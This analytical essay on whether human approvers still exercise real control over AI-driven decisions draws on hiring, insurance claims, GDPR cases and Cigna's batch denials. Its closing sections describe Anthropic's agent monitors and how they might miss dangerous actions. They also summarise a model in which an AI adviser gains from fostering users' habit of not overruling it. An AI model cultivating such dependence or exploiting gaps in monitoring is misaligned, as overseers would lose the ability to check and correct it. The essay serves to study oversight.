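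In October Amrita Ahuja, then both chief financial officer and chief operating officer, predicted that more companies would put AI agents on their organisation charts. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending* that Ahuja had already heard of a couple doing so, and that she expected workers to be responsible for training and deploying the agents. Such a chart would at least show outsiders where a company used AI agents, but not whether the people listed beside them read what the agents produced.

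More cuts followed on 4 November. Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, which relays reporting by Business Insider, describes an internal notice of job cuts in customer operations, risk operations and learning content production. The notice mentioned better tools for routine tasks, without naming AI, and changes to some reporting lines. Dorsey had argued in February that one large cut was better than repeated ones. The company was not short of money, since its third-quarter gross profit was 22% higher than a year earlier.

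Eight months after Block abolished the title of manager, some of its staff still reported to somebody, and it still had a chief executive and a chief financial officer. The people at the top stayed, as Drago and Laine would expect, but the layers beneath them went early, and a later cut fell on operations staff who handled routine work. If Dorsey is right about faster products, they are evidence about productivity rather than about who makes decisions. Block has talked more openly than any other company about replacing managers with AI, but it has revealed little about where their authority went, and in these reports it has not disclosed which decisions the AI system makes or how often employees reject its suggestions.

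### Managers who overruled a hiring test

A company does not always lose out when its managers lose discretion. The best-known evidence for this comes from recruitment. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red. The firms encouraged recruiting managers to consider the rating, but managers could still hire whomever they preferred, and often did.

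A manager might overrule the test because she learned something in the interview or because she liked the applicant's taste in football. Hoffman and colleagues put both into one equation for what the manager gets from a hire:

*U = (1 − k)a + kb*

Here *a* is the applicant's value to the firm, *b* is everything else that attracts the manager, including her mistakes about who will be good, and *k* is the weight she gives *b*. Better private information and a higher *k* both lead to more exceptions, so the number of exceptions can't distinguish a shrewd manager from a biased one. We can tell them apart by how their hires turn out, because exceptions based only on information should produce better hires.

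The study counted an exception each time a manager hired someone over a better-rated applicant who went unhired. To compare managers with different applicants, it divided each manager's exceptions by the largest number possible. Suppose 20 people apply for four jobs, and the test rates ten of them green (best), six yellow and four red (worst). A manager who hires three greens and one yellow has passed over seven greens for that yellow, which makes seven exceptions. If she had hired all four reds, each would have gone ahead of 16 better-rated people, making 64. Her exception rate is therefore 7/64, or 11%, even though a quarter of her hires went against the test. The average rate in the study was 22%, which does not mean that managers rejected 22% of recommendations.

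Introducing the test increased the average time people stayed in the job by about 25%. That gain matters in jobs where half of new hires leave within 99 days and the first weeks are spent on paid training. But at the same location, people hired by managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher left 6% to 7% sooner.

Hoffman and colleagues also looked at better-rated applicants whom a manager passed over at first and hired in a later month. Greens and yellows passed over for reds stayed about 14% and 12% longer than the reds. If managers had had good private reasons for hiring the reds first, the reds should have stayed longer. Greens passed over for yellows stayed only 4% longer, and that estimate is too imprecise to rely on. Managers also didn't seem to be accepting shorter stays in return for higher output. Among the quarter of hires with data on output per hour, those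 hired by managers who made more exceptions were no more productive, though these estimates are imprecise too.

The study didn't assign discretion to managers at random. It also lacked records of job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would look as if she had overruled the test. The result still held in groups with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, where this mix-up is less likely. Hoffman and colleagues also warn that taking discretion away could demoralise managers and would waste the knowledge of the good ones. The recruiters generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had few chances to find out that they had been wrong.

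These managers had real authority and, on average, used it badly. A firm that required them to follow the test would probably have kept its staff longer, but it would also have moved a type of decision from people to software. A board can reasonably want staff to stay longer and still need to know about that shift.

### Adjustments that improved results

In other work, people's changes helped. Robert Fildes and colleagues, in *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (2009), examined more than 60,000 sales forecasts at four companies where planners could change the software's figures. At three of the companies, the changes made the forecasts more accurate on average. A planner may know things that last year's sales figures can't show, such as that a promotion starts next week or that a large customer has gone bankrupt.

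In a field experiment at a car-parts retailer, Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha found that letting merchants override the company's stocking software reduced profits overall but raised them for products whose sales were still growing. Past data are the poorest guide for those products. Hoffman and colleagues mention similar evidence from more complex work. Li and Agha found that expert reviewers of scientific proposals provided information about quality that CVs and other measures missed, and Frederiksen, Kahn and Lange found that managers' discretion in judging performance could be valuable in a highly skilled service profession.

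Human judgement therefore seems to add most where the person knows something the software doesn't and can find out later whether she was right. This suggests that the recruiters' judgement added less, because they had the interview but seldom saw what became of the people they hired. It is also a reason to worry about a claims head who has lost her assistants.

In the forecasting study, large adjustments tended to improve accuracy the most, while small ones often reduced it. Lowering a forecast was also much more likely to improve it than raising it, which suggests that many planners were too optimistic. A planner who raised every forecast by 2% would have had an override rate of 100%, but the forecasts would probably have been more accurate without the changes.

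## Listing who proposes, approves and can reverse each decision

The planner's override rate covers only the step where someone accepts or changes a figure. To find out whether software has taken over a decision, an assessor also needs to know who produced the figure, what else the planner could have chosen and who could undo the result. The assessment should therefore begin with a list of decisions rather than jobs, because a job includes many decisions, which often pass through other jobs too.

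### The lines of the list

Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, divide a decision into four stages:

- initiation, in which someone proposes what to do;
- ratification, in which someone chooses the proposals to go ahead with;
- implementation, in which someone carries them out;
- monitoring, in which someone measures how well the people involved did and rewards them accordingly.

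Initiation and implementation make up "decision management", and ratification and monitoring make up "decision control". Large organisations usually keep the two apart. The people who propose and carry out decisions have knowledge that is hard to pass on, but they bear little of the loss if things go wrong, so somebody else approves and checks their work. In a small firm, one or two people may know everything relevant and carry out all four stages. They usually own the firm, so they bear the losses from their own mistakes.

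Software loses nothing when a claim goes wrong, so by the same reasoning, a company that lets it propose and carry out decisions should have a person approve and check them.

The first of the four stages is a proposal, but software can settle a good deal before then, so the list needs four more lines: who sets the objective, who chooses the options shown, what happens if nobody acts, and who can reverse the result. It also helps to tie authority to particular actions, as *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* does. Someone may have the right to recommend but not to approve, or to point out a fault but not to stop the work, so an entry such as "involved in claims" is too vague to be useful.

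### An insurer that decides 1,000 claims a day

A larger imaginary insurer decides 1,000 claims a day. It used to have fifty claims handlers and five team leaders. Software has replaced the handlers, and the team leaders still approve every claim.

| Line | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the objective | Claims director, in written guidelines | Claims director, in instructions to the software, and the supplier, in training it |
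| Chooses the options shown | Handler | Software |
| Proposes (initiation) | Handler | Software |
| Approves (ratification) | Team leader | Team leader |
| Carries it out (implementation) | Handler | Software |
| If nobody acts | The claim stays open | The draft takes effect after two days |
| Checks the results (monitoring) | Team leader, who rereads some closed files | Software, which produces a monthly report |
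| Can reverse it | Handler, if the customer telephones | Complaints team, if the customer writes within 30 days |

The approval line is the only one that stays the same, and it is the one a log of signatures records. The software does all of the decision management and, through its monthly report, part of the decision control. Only the team leader's approval still separates the two.

Even that line may involve less human control than it appears to. Suppose the team leaders get through only 900 claims a day. Under the old arrangement, the other 100 would have waited, and by Friday the director would have had a backlog of 500 claims, many angry customers and an obvious shortage of reviewers. Now the 100 drafts take effect by default two days later without anyone's approval, so no backlog builds up and the shortage is easier to miss.

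The last line, who can reverse the decision, changes similarly. Before automation, a handler who remembered the file could reopen it during a phone call. Now reversals go through the complaints team, which sees only customers who think they have lost money and are willing to write in, so it will probably never hear about the customers the software overpaid.

The table shows where to look for a loss of human control, but it doesn't show that the insurer now decides claims badly. Fifty handlers may each have interpreted the director's guidelines differently, and the software may list an option that a tired handler would have forgotten. The "before" column is the harder one to complete because much of what handlers did was never in the guidelines, so the insurer should interview them before they leave.

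### How control of the options can steer a decision

The options line matters, even though a team leader can in theory choose something that isn't on her screen, because the supplier limits what the system can recommend. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, defines this set as the range of recommendations a system can realistically produce, given how its supplier trained it. Park describes three levels of control: the supplier trains the model, the company writes its instructions and fits it into the workflow, and the employee asks the question. The company and the employee can change the recommendation within this range, but they can't widen it.

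For a choice between two options, Park derives how far the system would have to move. Suppose that, when the question is worded neutrally, it recommends the cautious option with probability *p*, which is above one half. To make it recommend the other option more often than not, the company has to shift its behaviour by more than

*½ ln(1 / (4p(1 − p)))*

on a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The required shift is 0.51 if *p* is 0.9, 1.61 if it is 0.99 and 2.76 if it is 0.999. Training limits how large a shift is possible. The company can't look up this limit, but it can put the same case to the system many times, with and without its own reasons for preferring the other option, and see whether the recommendation changes.

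Park did this with 20 business dilemmas. In one, tests at a food company show contamination that is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either keep producing and monitor the levels or halt production and find the source. Each model answered 50 times with neutral wording and 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure: a duty to shareholders, a financial crisis and competition from rivals. The table includes only the dilemmas in which the model leaned towards the cautious option to begin with.

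| Model | Dilemmas where it first preferred caution | Times pressure reversed its preference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before alignment training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B after alignment training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (2%) |

The two Llama versions differ only in the training that followed the basic model, so that training probably explains the difference between them. It also changed which group the model ranked first. When Park asked the models to rank five groups affected by a decision, the basic Llama put shareholders first in 69% of its answers and customers first in 8%. The version with further training put shareholders first in 28% and customers first in 42%. Its rankings were about as lopsided as the basic model's.

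Rigidity can be good. A sensible human adviser wouldn't worry less about contaminated food because the company was short of money, and the three kinds of pressure gave the models no new facts about the food. The experiment also used small models that newer systems outperform, gave them deliberately simple instructions, and involved no managers. It therefore shows that suppliers can narrow the recommendations a company receives, but it doesn't measure how often managers follow them.

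Choosing a supplier can still amount to choosing a policy. In dilemmas about harm to third parties, pressure reversed GPT's preference in seven of nine cases and Claude's in one. Suppose the insurer's rules let an investigator inspect a suspicious roof without warning the customer. Software trained to be strict about privacy may never suggest this. The team leader would keep choosing freely among the remaining options, and neither she nor the director would have decided to give up unannounced inspections.

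Park also suggests that companies may prefer to hand software the decisions their staff argue about, because its recommendation ends the argument. They might then get worse at settling such disputes. Park doesn't test this, but the possibility is a reason to put the most contested decisions near the top of the list.

### How the law decides whether a person took part

Courts and regulators have had to answer a similar question about who decided. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. Companies may still make such decisions if a contract requires it, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for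 human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

Two rulings in 2023 made it harder for companies to escape the rule by adding a single human signature, which the word "solely" might seem to allow.

The first concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that gives banks and other companies scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase some of it. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

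The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges were concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the credit agency could call its score a preparatory step and owe the customer no explanation, while the bank generally couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated. The Court left the German court to decide whether national law contained a valid exception, according to the CJEU's *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023).

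The Court focused on who proposed the decision rather than who approved it. Its test comes close to identifying who has real authority, but it doesn't consider whether the bank was wise to rely on the score, so a bank that followed an excellent score would be in the same position as one that followed a bad score out of laziness. Because a separate company supplied the score, the case doesn't settle how a court would treat software that an insurer runs itself.

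The second ruling, from the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, concerned the Uber drivers mentioned earlier, whose dismissals the company's staff had reviewed. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, software flagged suspected fraud, and two members of a risk team then made the final decision. Under internal protocols, they had to consider other facts and circumstances as well as the software's information. In 2021 a lower court had accepted this account because the drivers had not contested it, according to EU Law Analysis (2021).

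On appeal, Uber had to show what the reviewers had contributed, and it couldn't. The court overturned the earlier ruling on this point, as Turner (2023) notes, and treated three of the four dismissals as solely automated. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures of cases where the risk team had talked to a driver and then decided whether to keep him. The court did not treat the fourth dismissal as solely automated, because Uber had interviewed the driver before it closed his account. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that in October 2023 the court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply with the April ruling.

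The interview made it plausible that a person had taken part, but it didn't prove that they had reached an independent view. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on the rulings, cites European guidelines that, like the ICO's draft, require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. He also criticises the court for limiting the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions. People may need an explanation just as much when an algorithm plays a crucial supporting part in a decision a human finally makes. The limit also gives companies a reason to add a reviewer, even one who changes nothing.

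In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million under Article 22 for closing or suspending drivers' accounts with no human involvement. The French authority, CNIL, had received the original complaint. Its *Automated decisions* (2026) lists temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, and both temporary and permanent suspensions for low customer ratings. Uber said it would appeal. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that the company denies ever automating permanent deactivations and calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

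The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 is stricter, but it covers only people who work through digital platforms, such as drivers and couriers. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract, or to do something equally harmful. The worker's consent doesn't remove this requirement. Workers can also ask for an explanation of decisions that software supported but didn't make, which closes part of the gap that Metikoš describes.

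Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. A directive binds private companies only through those laws, so a platform has to check what each country has adopted. Courts have had almost no time to consider whether a quick signature counts as a decision taken by a human being. The Amsterdam ruling suggests that companies should keep evidence of what their reviewers contributed.

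### Mistakes in drawing up the list

The easiest decisions to miss are those that no longer reach a person. An assessor who starts from the imaginary insurer's approval log will find 1,000 claims a day, each with a team leader's name on it. But suppose that 1,150 people a day begin to report a loss on the insurer's website, where a chatbot tells some of them that their policy doesn't cover it, and 150 give up before filing a claim. Handlers used to judge on the telephone whether a policy covered a loss. Now the chatbot does, and when someone gives up, there is no claim for anyone to approve or reject.

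Some of the 150 will have changed their minds, so the figure is an upper limit. To get this figure, the assessor has to count everyone who asked the insurer for something and find out what happened to each of them.

WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of the writ in a class action against Uber, alleges that software decides which driver gets each ride and how much he earns from it, without any human involvement. The claimant's experts made a preliminary estimate that 48% of the drivers in their Dutch data had ended up earning less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. These are one side's figures, but an assessor who listed only dismissals would leave out decisions that affect every driver on every trip.

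Another mistake is to write only "software" on a line, as the table above does for brevity. A real list should also record which version of the software is in use and which person or company can change its settings. Park recommends repeating the tests whenever the supplier updates the model.

The list can also be too coarse or too detailed. A single entry for "claims" would hide that team leaders study subsidence claims but sign burst-pipe claims without reading them, and an entry for every file would be useless too. A reasonable rule is to split an entry wherever the options, the sums at stake or the people involved differ enough to change who really decides.

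Policy documents are a poor source for the list because they describe how the company meant decisions to work. Uber's reviewers were supposed to look beyond the software's signal under its protocols, but the court still wanted to know what they had actually done. Shariff's untested audit would use decision logs, a map of who consults whom, and interviews to measure how far actual authority differs from documented authority. Business, technical and governance staff would each have to confirm the result, because each can spot errors the others would miss. A simpler option is to add a second column for what happens in practice and ask the people named in the first column to help fill it in.

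The right to reverse a decision needs the same check. Uber told the four drivers that its decision was final and that it would not reactivate their accounts, so the assessor could list nobody with the power to reverse it. In other cases, the name listed may be out of date. If the insurer's procedures allow the claims handler to reopen a file, but the last handler left in March, nobody can reopen it. The assessor should record how long the listed person has to act, what a reversal costs, and whether that person still has access to the system.

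## Reading the records for signs that approval has become a formality

Once an assessor knows who approves each decision, the company's ordinary records give a first idea of whether those people actually decide anything. Most systems log when a draft reached a reviewer, when she approved it and whether she changed it. Payroll data give the number of reviewers and their hours. The assessor can usually get this data without running an experiment or relying on what the reviewers say.

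### Time for each approval

The larger imaginary insurer decides 1,000 claims a day, and five team leaders approve all of them. A seven-hour shift has 25,200 seconds, so the most time they can give each claim is

*reviewers × 25,200 seconds / claims*

That comes to 126 seconds per claim with five reviewers and 25 seconds with one. If a file takes ten minutes to read, one person can read 42 in a shift, so five people can read at most 21% of the day's claims and one person at most 4.2%. Reviewers approve the rest without reading the files, however conscientious they are.

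The company will probably dispute the ten-minute figure. A windscreen claim may take one minute and a subsidence claim a whole morning, and a good summary can shorten both. The assessor can settle this by timing a few experienced people on a sample of files and asking them to reach their own conclusions before they see the software's.

The average time per claim also doesn't show how the team leaders divide their time. They average 126 seconds whether they spend about two minutes on every claim, or ten minutes on each of 200 claims and seven or eight seconds on each of the other 800. The second way may well be better, provided they pick the right 200. The assessor should therefore look at the spread of times for each type of claim.

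A log usually records how long a file was open, not how long anyone spent reading it. Short times are therefore better evidence than long ones. Nobody can read forty pages in five seconds, whereas a file that was open for an hour may have been left on the screen while the reviewer did something else.

### Cigna's batch denials

In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how the US health insurer Cigna rejected some of its claims. A system called PxDx flagged treatments that were not on Cigna's list of those accepted for the patient's diagnosis, and a company doctor then signed the denial. According to internal documents, the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said that the doctors signed in batches and never opened the patient's file. One former Cigna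 doctor said it took ten seconds to sign fifty denials.

One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Even a doctor who spent seven hours a day on these claims for 40 days would have had about eight seconds for each. This estimate uses only the number of claims and the working time available, so it doesn't depend on how the 1.2-second figure was calculated.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete", and said it was incorrect that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said the system was meant to speed up payment by automatically approving claims with the right diagnosis codes, and that the reviews took place after treatment and so never denied anybody care. The company gave a fuller account in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing by Cigna and patients who had sued it. There it said medical directors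 looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, and could approve the denial if they agreed. It called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but offered no figure of its own.

Cigna's health plans stated that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. The company argued that it had complied because doctors used the system. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected that reading because it would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", which conflicted with the plain language of the plans. The judge also thought that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not be overseeing the algorithm. However, a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss has to assume that the patients' allegations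 are true, so the order does not establish what the doctors did.

The patients lost on other points. The judge dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits because they had not shown which terms of their plans covered the treatment. Three of the six could not pursue their complaint about PxDx, because Cigna testified that it had no PxDx denial letters for them and they had no evidence to the contrary. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. By August 2026 the company had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The trial was then scheduled for November 2027.

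If the former employees are right, the doctors' approval was nominal. It is less clear that software had taken over the decision. PxDx applied a list that people at Cigna had drawn up, so those people held much of the discretion. Doctors had not previously judged all these claims one by one either, because reviewing a claim could cost a few hundred dollars and Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small bills without review. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. According to a company presentation, Cigna was paying for every such test without review, and the change would deny an estimated 17,800-plus claims a year and save about $2.4 million. For that test, the software did not take a decision away from a doctor. The doctor's signature was new, and it gave patients the impression that somebody had considered their case.

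### Why a low override rate proves little

A company that wants to show that its reviewers are satisfied with the software may point to a low override rate. The model of the claims head helps to explain why this is weak evidence. As before, E is the reviewer's chance of working out a claim for herself, here by reading the file, and α is her congruence with the software. If she changes a recommendation only when she has read the file and disagrees, then

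*override rate = E(1 − α)*

The recommendations she would have changed, but let through because she didn't read the file, make up a share of

*(1 − E)(1 − α)*

All four departments in this table have an override rate of 1%, or ten claims in every thousand:

| Share of files read (E) | Congruence (α) | Overrides per 1,000 | Let through, though an informed reviewer would have changed them |
|---|---|---|---|
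| 1.00 | 0.99 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.98 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.21 | 0.95 | 10 | 38 |
| 0.042 | 0.76 | 10 | 228 |

In the second department, reviewers read half the files and rarely disagree with the software. In the last, one person handles 1,000 files a day. She reads 42, disagrees with the software on about a quarter of those, and approves the other 958 unread. As a result, nearly 23% of the insurer's decisions are ones she would have changed if she had read the file. The two departments have about the same override rate, so a director who saw only that rate could not tell them apart.

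The time figures help here. Dividing the second formula by the first gives

*share let through = override rate × (1 − E)/E*

The assessor rarely knows E, but she can calculate its maximum from the number of reviewers and the time each file takes. With five reviewers and ten minutes a file, E is at most 0.21, so an override rate of 1% implies that they let through at least 3.8%. With one reviewer, that minimum rises to nearly 23%. A low override rate should therefore worry the board more when reviewers have little time to read.

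All this assumes that a file's contents do not affect whether a reviewer reads it, but good reviewers choose which files to read. Suppose the software gets only ten claims in a thousand wrong, and an experienced reviewer uses her 42 readings on the files that look odd. She might find eight of the ten errors and let two through, but the formula would give more than 180 let through. A tired reviewer may instead read the short files and approve the long ones unread, and then the formula gives too low a figure. An assessor can get some idea of which is happening by comparing the files that reviewers opened with those they did not, for instance by length and by the amount of money at stake.

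The formula also assumes that nobody changes a recommendation without reading the file. A company that sets its reviewers a target, such as changing 3% of drafts, gives them a reason to make changes without reading. They can meet the target by taking £10 off a few payments, and the log will look better than before.

A fall in the rate over several months is just as hard to interpret. The rate halves if E halves, but it also halves if a software update raises α from 0.98 to 0.99, the kind of change that led Alibaba's packers to override less. To find out how well reviewers would catch wrong recommendations, someone has to plant some and count how many they catch.

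### Other signs in the log

Comparing days with different volumes gets around part of this difficulty. The software is the same on busy and quiet days, so congruence should be about the same too. Suppose the five team leaders can read at most 210 files a day, and α is 0.95. They will override about ten claims whether the day brings 700 or 1,400. The override rate falls by half, from 1.5% to 0.75%, although nobody's opinion of the software has changed. If they had read every file, the number of overrides would have doubled and the rate would have stayed the same. A number of overrides that stays flat while volume rises therefore suggests that the reviewers have run out of time. The assessor has to compare similar claims, though, because the day after a storm may bring hundreds of simple roof claims that the software handles well.

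Batch approvals are the easiest sign to find, but they can be innocent. A careful team leader may read fifty files during the day and sign them all within ten seconds at five o'clock. The assessor needs to know when she opened each file as well as when she signed it. If the system doesn't record when people open files, or lets them approve from a list without opening anything, the company can't show that anyone looked at the files.

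Identical reasons are weaker evidence, because an insurer may have good legal grounds for sending the same paragraph to everyone with the same exclusion. A reason that doesn't fit the case is stronger evidence. One of the patients in ProPublica's report, a doctor named Nick van Terheyden, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying he had no previously documented deficiency, even though his own doctor had used the test to document it.

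Repeated sentences are a less useful sign now that language models can word every rejection letter differently and mention each customer's name and street. An assessor who searches only for repetition will find nothing, even if no person has read any of the letters. It is probably better to compare each final letter with the software's draft and count how often the reviewer added a fact that the draft lacked.

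Successful appeals against decisions that a reviewer approved can identify particular mistakes, but they are a poor guide to how many there are. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal against a PxDx denial. If half of those appeals succeeded, the insurer would know that at least 2.5% of its denials were wrong. It would not know how many of the other denials were wrong, because some people who don't appeal have no case and others pay a few hundred dollars to avoid the trouble. Appeals also rarely reveal overpayments, because hardly anyone appeals against being paid too much.

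An appeal can succeed even if the first reviewer was careful. Cigna says its medical directors would reverse a denial if the patient supplied information showing that the treatment was necessary, and a reviewer can't be blamed for missing a document that arrived later. The assessor should separate appeals that succeeded on new information from those that succeeded on what the company already had or could easily have looked up. It also matters who hears the appeal. Cigna's second reviewer upheld Van Terheyden's denial, but an outside doctor reversed it seven months after his test. If outside reviewers reverse far more decisions than internal ones in similar cases, the internal appeal may be a formality too.

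The last thing to check is what the company measures about its reviewers. Cigna's medical directors received monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. A manager who counts a reviewer's approvals but never checks whether they were right is telling her fairly clearly that volume matters more than accuracy.

### How people approve the work of AI agents

Developers who use AI agents leave unusually detailed records of approval. As mentioned earlier, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes and 3% of its requests to take a single step. In the override formula, 1 − α can't be more than 1, so E can't be lower than the override rate. If nobody rejects anything blindly, users must have considered at least 39% of plans, but they may have considered as few as 3% of single-step requests. The 3% rejection rate could mean that they read every request and disagree with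 3%, or that they read one in ten and disagree with 30% of those.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. A long stretch without interruption is therefore ambiguous, because an expert who has given good instructions may leave the agent alone for as long as a novice who has stopped paying attention.

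Within Anthropic, software now does much of the checking. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes figures on how the company oversees its own agents, which the Chinese technology news site IT之家 details in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). One monitoring system checks actions before an agent carries them out. In August 2026, it blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions the agents made. Another system examines finished work, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and passes the 50 or so with the highest priority to people.

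People could not have approved a billion decisions themselves. At one second each, that would have taken about 1,900 people working full-time for the month. But the blocking rate has the same weakness as an override rate. A rate of one in 47,000 could mean either that the agents hardly ever do anything dangerous or that the monitor misses most of the dangerous things they do. People read 50 transcripts, one in 2,000 of those flagged, and the software chose which ones.

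Approval can also become a habit over time, as the rise in automatic approvals among Claude Code users suggests. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models how this can happen with an AI that only gives advice. Reliance is the share of a person's behaviour that simply follows the advice, and it changes according to

*next reliance = (1 − δ) × reliance + η × (1 − reliance)*

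where η is how strongly use builds reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades. With invented monthly values of 0.10 for η and 0.05 for δ, a reviewer who starts at zero follows the advice automatically 10% of the time after one month and 57% after a year. An assessor who checked the records only in the first month would be reassured too early.

Oberman describes the loss as an "accumulated habit of not overruling". An adviser that earns a reward each time the user approves can have an incentive to encourage this habit if the relationship lasts long enough. In his example, encouraging it benefits the adviser in sessions of sixteen rounds but not fifteen. The model is deliberately simplified, and Oberman does not test it on real reviewers.

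### Handing over judgement in conversation

Many people consult an AI assistant without any approval step, so there is no override rate to examine. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead used an automated, privacy-preserving method to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for three risks: that the user might form false beliefs about reality, leave moral judgements to the assistant, or let it take decisions and actions that depend on the user's values.

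Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health than in technical ones. Some users asked for complete romantic messages over fifty or a hundred exchanges and seemed to send them as written. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Among conversations that users had given feedback on, moderate or severe risk became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kind of person who gives feedback may also have changed.

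These rates can't be applied to workplaces. The study covers consumer chats, assesses each transcript separately and mostly measures the potential for disempowerment, because the researchers usually couldn't observe what the user did next. Its definition of disempowerment also leaves out much of what a board would want to know. Neither deferring to an assistant nor losing a skill counts in itself. A claims head who approved every draft unread would not count as disempowered if she had no false beliefs and the drafts reflected her values.

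Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe risk more often than average. An employer whose managers say they like the software has therefore learned little about who is deciding.

### Figures for a whole firm

A board can't study every department's log, but it can follow a few figures for the whole firm. One is the number of decisions per remaining person. When the insurer had fifty claims handlers, each dealt with 20 claims a day and had 21 minutes for each. The five team leaders now approve 200 each. At ten minutes a file, a person can read at most 42 a day, so the team leaders could no longer read every file once their load passed that number. The director could have worked out in advance when that would happen.

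To get this figure right, the board should divide the number of decisions by the number of people who can judge them. Two hundred people in marketing shouldn't be included if they can't judge subsidence claims. The board should also count the same kind of decision throughout. *Anthropic стверджує, що Клод керує 26% її досліджень та розробок* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, relays that more than 30,000 agents were working at Anthropic at once in August. Many of the billion decisions they made that month were presumably tiny, such as opening a file. An insurer that counted every step its software takes would get an alarmingly high ratio that had little to do with claims.

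A queue for human review is in some ways reassuring, because work piles up only if reviewers take time over it and nothing goes ahead without them. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. If a queue disappears when the company has neither hired reviewers nor sent them less work, the board should find out whether reviewers are working faster or have stopped reviewing.

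The other figure is Anthropic's estimate that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Led" is the level just below full autonomy. According to IT之家, it means the AI completes most of a task from high-level instructions while people only supervise. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work and fully autonomous in none of it.

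"Supervision" here refers to how people and AI divide the work, not how closely people check it. A researcher who reruns the agent's experiment and one who glances at the chart and approves it both count as supervising, so the 26% would be the same whichever was typical. The company would need review times or test results to tell them apart.

Anthropic also used Claude to measure how automated its work was. It sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude grader rated the level of automation. Employees may judge the level of automation differently. In an earlier Anthropic survey, they reported using Claude in 60% of their work but said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of it.

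METR, an independent evaluator, examined Anthropic from August to October 2026 using internal data and staff interviews. METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping the researchers, but that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. Globaia summarises this conclusion as assisted but not yet autonomous. It fits the finding that Claude did none of the work fully autonomously, but it doesn't test how carefully people supervised the quarter of the work that Claude led.

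OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers often run several agents at once, while people still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. The company could be right that people hold real authority, but someone who chooses between research directions using results that agents produced and summarised is in much the same position as the claims head with her drafts.

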